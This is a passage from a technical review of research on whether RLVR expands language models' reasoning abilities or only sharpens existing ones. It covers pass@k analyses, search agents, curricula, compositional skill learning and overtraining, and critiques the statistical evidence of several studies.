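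The theorem is compatible with pure sharpening. It implies that training should make existing correct reasoning more common when p_c is small but above zero, but if p_c is zero, the model never writes a correct chain for training to reinforce. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement on new problems, and that its assumption can fail where pretraining has left the model with a mistaken belief that happens to produce right answers.

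### Agents that search for information

An agent that searches for information can use one result to choose its next search, which a model that must answer at once can't do, however many samples it draws. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of searching. When T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

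They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that draw on two paragraphs of text. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on one worked search sequence for each of the same questions. The agents searched ten paragraphs per question, of which two were relevant. The main test was 100 "bridge" questions, in which the first search should reveal what to search for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film. With up to five rounds of searching, the results on these questions were:

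| k | Base model | After GRPO | After fine-tuning on worked searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| 64 | 77.0% | 81.0% | 73.0% |

The GRPO-trained agent did slightly worse than the base model when given one attempt per question and better when given 64, the reverse of the crossover in mathematics. It solved five questions that the base model failed in all 64 attempts, and it failed one that the base model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent can do.

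The evidence for this is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. A base model with a 2% chance of answering a question correctly would fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time. An earlier version of the trained agent, saved 150 steps before the end, led the base model by only one question. On 100 MATH500 problems that were not used in training, three changed in each direction.

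The difference between GRPO and fine-tuning is clearer. The GRPO-trained agent solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned agent solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This suggests that GRPO made better use of those 200 questions than fine-tuning did, but it doesn't show an advantage over the base model.

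The number of search rounds mattered far more than the training. Given 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 3% of the bridge questions without searching, 67% with one search and 76% with two. Many of these questions therefore did not require a chain of searches, although Zhai and colleagues describe them as impossible to answer with a single search.

Zhai and colleagues' account of the mechanism is also close to sharpening. They describe the training as "reweighting" strategies that the base model already had. On all five newly solved questions, the base model had found the first piece of information but failed to turn it into a good second search. The trained agent's searches looked typical of the base model, and most of the difference was in how it reasoned about the results.

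### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every rollout fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this by adding solutions from a teacher model. They train in three rounds. In each round, they first sample every training problem 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solves. The teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model trains on those solutions. GRPO then continues on a range of problems chosen to include enough that the model can sometimes solve.

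They applied this curriculum to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, pass@256 was 26.7% both before training and after plain RLVR, but 45.6% after the curriculum. The effect of plain RLVR varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, but cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500.

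Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 samples. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these within the same number of samples. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in about 38 cases that the base models had solved.

This is expansion for a budget of 256 samples, although a model with a success probability of about 1.2% per sample could still fail 256 times in a row. It is not evidence that RLVR alone expands ability, because the teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, which can raise coverage by itself. Cai and colleagues report no model that received those solutions without the reinforcement learning.

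Some of the numbers also look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition solutions, scores 0.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. A short limit on answer length or a fault in reading the answers would explain this better than a lack of ability. Training could then appear to add ability by teaching a model to finish within the limit or use the expected format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues count 86 problems that the base model could not solve, but its benchmark scores imply only about 53.

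### Learning to combine known skills

Synthetic tasks give researchers more control over what a model knows before RLVR. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform a string of text, for instance by removing repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so that no model could have seen them in pretraining or guess what they did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately by training on its own correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues then hid the definitions and used GRPO to train the model to predict the output of one function applied to the result of another. The tests combined functions that had not appeared in the GRPO training.

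Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the model had trained on no more than two. Training with GRPO on single functions had almost no effect on these problems. Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the two-function problems also had almost no effect, and accuracy with three functions never rose above 2.6%. Improvement in this setting therefore required both reinforcement learning and problems that combined functions.

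The pass@k curves depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model as k grew, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested models on problems that the base models could already solve with enough samples.

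A widening gap doesn't prove that the starting model had zero probability of solving the problems. Suppose a model handles each function in a chain correctly with probability 0.2 before training and 0.7 afterwards. On a chain of eight functions, its success probability rises from 0.0000026 to 0.058, and its pass@1024 rises from 0.3% to almost 100%. Training that only sharpens the model's reliability on each step can therefore expand the set of whole problems it can solve in practice.

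The errors that Yuan and colleagues observed are consistent with this explanation. On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's failures came from ignoring the nesting. After GRPO on the two-function problems, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After GRPO on nested string functions, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. A model with the string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

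Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. Reinforcement learning first made the single replacements more reliable and then merged several of them into valid shortcuts. The resulting model solved new problems that the pretrained one rarely solved, even with far more samples. They found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, it could find compressed solutions within 16 samples that it had rarely produced in 1,024 samples before.

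Other experiments show that models do not always learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but mostly failed when a problem required two of them together. This agrees with what Yuan and colleagues saw after training on single functions.

The results of *Select and Improve* (2026) are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues. The task was to solve a chain of small problems in finite-field arithmetic, passing each result to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though a model trained without those examples could solve the individual problems. The difference may be that this reinforcement learning began with longer chains than the two-function problems Yuan and colleagues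 used. If the model almost never completed a chain of three, it would have had few successes to learn from.

Training on combined problems also helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a method that joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 73.7% accuracy, against 46.4% when trained on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are averages over single attempts, so they do not show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

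Combining known skills may also be the limit of what such training can add. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate in training jumped after about 200 steps, and it could then combine types of motion that it had almost never combined correctly. But its success rate stayed near zero on motion that required a different kind of solution, such as special periodic paths.

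## Where the two sides disagree

A model that solves fewer problems at k = 256 after RLVR may still have learned to solve some new ones. Researchers disagree about what such a drop shows, and about how often a base model must succeed to count as having an ability. They also disagree about whether results from small open models apply to the strongest systems.

### Does a lower pass@k mean that the model learned nothing?

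Suqin Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that it does not, because RLVR spends most of its effort on problems where pass@k has almost no room to rise. For a problem with success probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

At k = 256, the rate at which pass@k increases with p is 256 when p = 0 but only about 4 × 10^−13 when p = 1/8. If one rollout in eight is correct and we estimate p as 1/8, pass@256 for that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but it also concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Suqin Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining.

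To observe the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. The share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. The averages on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, were:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
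| After epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs barely raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points, a loss that stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided. But pass@256 had already fallen 4.5 points in the first five epochs, while pass@1 was still rising quickly, so training for too long explains only about half of the total drop.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues also counted the problems that account for the fall. Of 976 test problems, including those from AIME 2025, the base model failed 265 in all 256 samples. The trained model solved 70 of these at least once after epoch 2, but only 38 after epoch 20. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

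Some of these changes are sampling noise. Suppose that p did not change and that c correct answers appeared in the two sets of 256 samples combined. The chance that all c fall in the later set is C(256, c) / C(512, c). This is one half for c = 1, about 3% for c = 5 and less than 1% for c = 7. At epoch 20, the gains and losses divide as follows:

| Correct answers in the set that had any | Problems gained | Problems lost |
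|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The evidence is much stronger for the losses than for the gains. The base model failed some problems in all 256 attempts partly through bad luck, so some would become "solvable" without any training. Sampling the base model another 256 times would show how many. The counts also imply that the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench is 71%, but the paper's main results give 78.5%, perhaps because answers were extracted differently in the two analyses.

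### Training only on unsolved problems

If the overtraining account is right, pass@256 should hold up better when training skips problems the model can already solve. To test this, Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained separate models, each only on problems with zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts out of eight. Training on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and it fell further as the number of successes rose.

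GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group is wrong, so this experiment gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. Training therefore shifted probability from the sampled wrong answers to other answers. That could raise pass@256 by making the answers more varied, without teaching the model a new method.

The base model can solve some of the problems with no successes. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight rollouts all fail 66% of the time, even though pass@256 is almost 1. The result shows that training need not reduce coverage, but it is weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability. It also comes from one run per method, on one 7-billion-parameter model.

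Bayesian Boundary Gating, a practical version of the idea, weights each problem by how much its pass@k could still rise and drops problems with at least four correct rollouts. The model trained with it had almost the same pass@256 as the base model on Minerva and OlympiadBench, and its pass@1 was 37.1% on both. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3% and the base model's was 53.3%, a difference of three problems.

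The formula behind this account also leaves out what training on one problem teaches the model about others. GRPO learns only from groups of answers that include both successes and failures, so all its updates come from problems that count as nearly solved under this account. In the nested-function experiments, updates from two-function problems greatly improved results on longer problems. Training on a problem can therefore raise pass@256 on other problems even if it doesn't raise it on that one.

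### Why some rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses the term "pass@k inversion" for a rise in pass@1 together with a fall in pass@k at large k. It attributes the fall to problems that the base model solves rarely but could solve with repeated sampling, those with a probability of success per attempt between about 0.002 and 0.1.

In an idealised form of training that averages over all possible rollouts, p would change to

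p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p),

where β measures the strength of the reward. This is higher than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. With β = 5, for example, a success probability of 0.01 would rise to 0.60. Real training sees only a few rollouts at a time, and for such a problem they are usually all wrong. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and may make the rare solution disappear before training has reinforced it.

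Zhou's remedy first samples the base model eight times on each training problem. If any answer is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. Otherwise, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model on that problem. Across three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 73.0% pass@256 on Omni-MATH, against 68.3% for plain GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Its pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for plain GRPO.

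These figures need replication. The two GRPO averages are identical to those Yue and colleagues reported after 150 steps, although Zhou's runs lasted 1,000 steps. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 among all problems. These numbers cannot both be right if they describe the same test.

Yang finds that how rarely the base model solves a problem does not by itself determine whether the trained model stops solving it. On average, RLVR improved results on hard problems, even in models whose pass@k curves crossed those of their base models. When the trained model still solved a problem that the base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, its success rate was typically two to seven times as high. This range overstates the typical gain because it excludes problems that the trained model did not solve in any attempt. Those were only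 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved, but they accounted for the trained model's whole deficit at large k.

According to Yang, the effect of training depends on how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. If they are scattered, training can make the correct answer more likely than any of them, but if most of them are the same, training may reinforce that wrong answer instead.

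It is also unclear whether the trained model has lost these solutions. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that, on Countdown puzzles, training mainly changed how the model began its solutions. Likelihoods changed 11 to 16 times more at the beginning than later on. Spreading attempts across different openings, or interpolating parameters in the later layers, restored up to 38% of solution coverage without changing pass@1.

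Yang tried a similar fix on competition problems by giving the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model. Most of the lost problems stayed unsolved. The results may differ because a Countdown solution is short, while a long mathematical argument gives the model many later chances to return to the wrong answer it tends to give.

### Training on pass@k itself

If ordinary RLVR trades coverage for reliability, an obvious response is to reward coverage directly. Walder and Karkhanis do this by giving each rollout credit for the sets it belongs to. From n rollouts, they consider every subset of size k and count a subset as successful if it contains a correct answer. If c rollouts are correct, the basic version of the method gives

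- k/n to each correct rollout, and
- (k/n) · [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)] to each wrong one.

For n = 8 and k = 4, if only one rollout is correct, it gets a reward of 0.5 and each wrong one gets about 0.21. Once five are correct, every subset of four contains a success, so every rollout gets 0.5 and training no longer favours the correct ones. Problems that the model solves fairly often therefore have little further effect on training.

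Walder and Karkhanis used a less noisy version of these rewards in their experiments. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, they compared ordinary training (k = 1) with training on pass@8:

| Test | Training objective | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | pass@1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| MATH | pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| ARC-AGI-1, easy subset | pass@1 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, easy subset | pass@8 | 26.7% | 44.5% |

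On MATH, the new objective increased coverage but slightly lowered pass@1. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, ordinary training stalled after finding solutions to 12% of the training puzzles, while pass@8 training found solutions to 84%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In another experiment, training on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to pass@1 improved coverage without lowering pass@1.

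*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also uses pass@k as the reward. It calculates the training signal with a formula instead of sampling groups at random, which removes one source of noise. The paper reports that the benefits can carry over to pass@1.

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. For a single problem, the gradient of pass@k, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest, equals the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), the same factor that Suqin Yuan and colleagues use. Training on pass@k therefore changes the size of the update but not its direction. The estimated update is zero if no rollout is correct, and the factor is close to zero if nearly all are correct.

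The derivation is sound, but it considers one problem at a time. Training combines updates from many problems, so changing their relative weights changes the direction of the combined update. At k = 8, a problem with p = 0.01 has a factor of 7.46, while one with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.0625. Relative to the easier problem, the harder one therefore gets about 119 times the weight it would get in ordinary training. This may be why the method helped on ARC-AGI-1.

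Yu is still right that, under either objective, a model cannot learn from a correct answer that never appears among its rollouts. Walder and Karkhanis compare training methods only up to k = 16, so their experiments do not show whether pass@k training makes a model outperform its base model at larger k.

### When is an ability already in the base model?

Given unlimited samples, a base model would eventually produce any answer, so a claim that it "already" has an ability needs to state k. For example, whether the model can solve a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row depends heavily on how many samples it is allowed.

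Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If RLVR raises the success rate per step to 98%, the trained model's chance is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

As with the chains of nested functions, sharpening the single steps expands what the model can do on the whole task. The base model would have only about a 0.1% chance of solving the task at least once in 1,024 attempts, and it would need more than 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance.

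What the verifier checks matters as much as the number of attempts. If it could mark each step separately, the base model could retry each step until it was right, which would take about two tries per step, or 40 in total. The same model can fail at almost any realistic k when the verifier checks only the final answer.

For agents, the budget must also include the number of rounds of interaction, which mattered more than training in Zhai and colleagues' search experiments.

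Those who see RLVR as sharpening can accept all of this and reply that the gains are still limited. More reliable steps do allow much longer tasks. At 98% per step, a model has an even chance of completing 34 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. But suppose one of the 20 steps needs an idea that the base model produces once in a billion attempts. If training never finds that idea, the model will still complete the whole task only once in a billion attempts, even if the other 19 steps become perfect. On this view, RLVR can combine and extend what a model knows, but it can't supply an idea the model lacks.

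The ceiling may rise during training, however, because new rollouts come from the updated model. Suppose a solution combines two ideas, and the base model uses each with probability 0.001. The two would appear together about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems first raises each probability to 0.1, the combination appears once in a hundred attempts, and about 8% of groups of eight rollouts will contain it. RLVR can then reinforce a solution that it had almost no chance of finding at the start. The experiment in which a model merged simple symbol replacements into shortcuts is consistent with this kind of progress, but it does not show how far such progress can go.

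### Do the results apply to frontier systems?

Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models. The most capable systems start from stronger pretrained models, and their developers can train them for much longer and on many more kinds of task. More training could widen the range of solutions a model finds, or it could repeat the overtraining seen in small models on a larger scale.

A rough estimate from an online forum suggests that extra attempts do not explain most of the progress between two OpenAI models. The estimate uses a model's task horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

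| | GPT-4 | o1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 times |
| pass@8 | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 times |

The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 was only slightly smaller at pass@8 than at pass@1. It should have been much smaller if o1 had only become more reliable at tasks that GPT-4 could already complete in a few attempts. But the calculation was informal, and eight attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which many crossovers appear. GPT-4 is also not known to be o1's base model, so some of the improvement may come from better pretraining.

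A direct test would sample a frontier model and its own base many times on the same problems. None of the 2026 experiments described above does this. Yue and colleagues' preliminary check of Magistral-medium came closer, but it dates from 2025 and covered only one model. Companies often keep the base versions of their strongest models private, and a released model may also have had supervised training, which can raise coverage by itself. DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero would allow a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to that base. Both are large open models, though no longer at the frontier.

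Yang's calculations suggest that adding problems to such a comparison helps more than adding samples per problem, once each problem has enough samples to reach the largest k of interest. For a difference like the one measured for DeepScaleR-1.5B with a 16,000-token limit, about a million answers across the two models would reveal the trained model's disadvantage 88% of the time if spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time if spread over 1,000.

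AI systems have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026. This is strong evidence of ability because the systems could not have copied the proofs from their training text, and a computer-checked proof cannot be a lucky final answer reached by faulty reasoning.

An AI system that finds a proof may rely on better pretraining, supervised examples, tools, proof checkers and many agents working in parallel, as well as reinforcement learning. If thousands of attempts produce one valid proof, the result shows what the system can find in that many attempts, but not how often a single attempt succeeds. To measure what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts, then compare the problems that each version solved.
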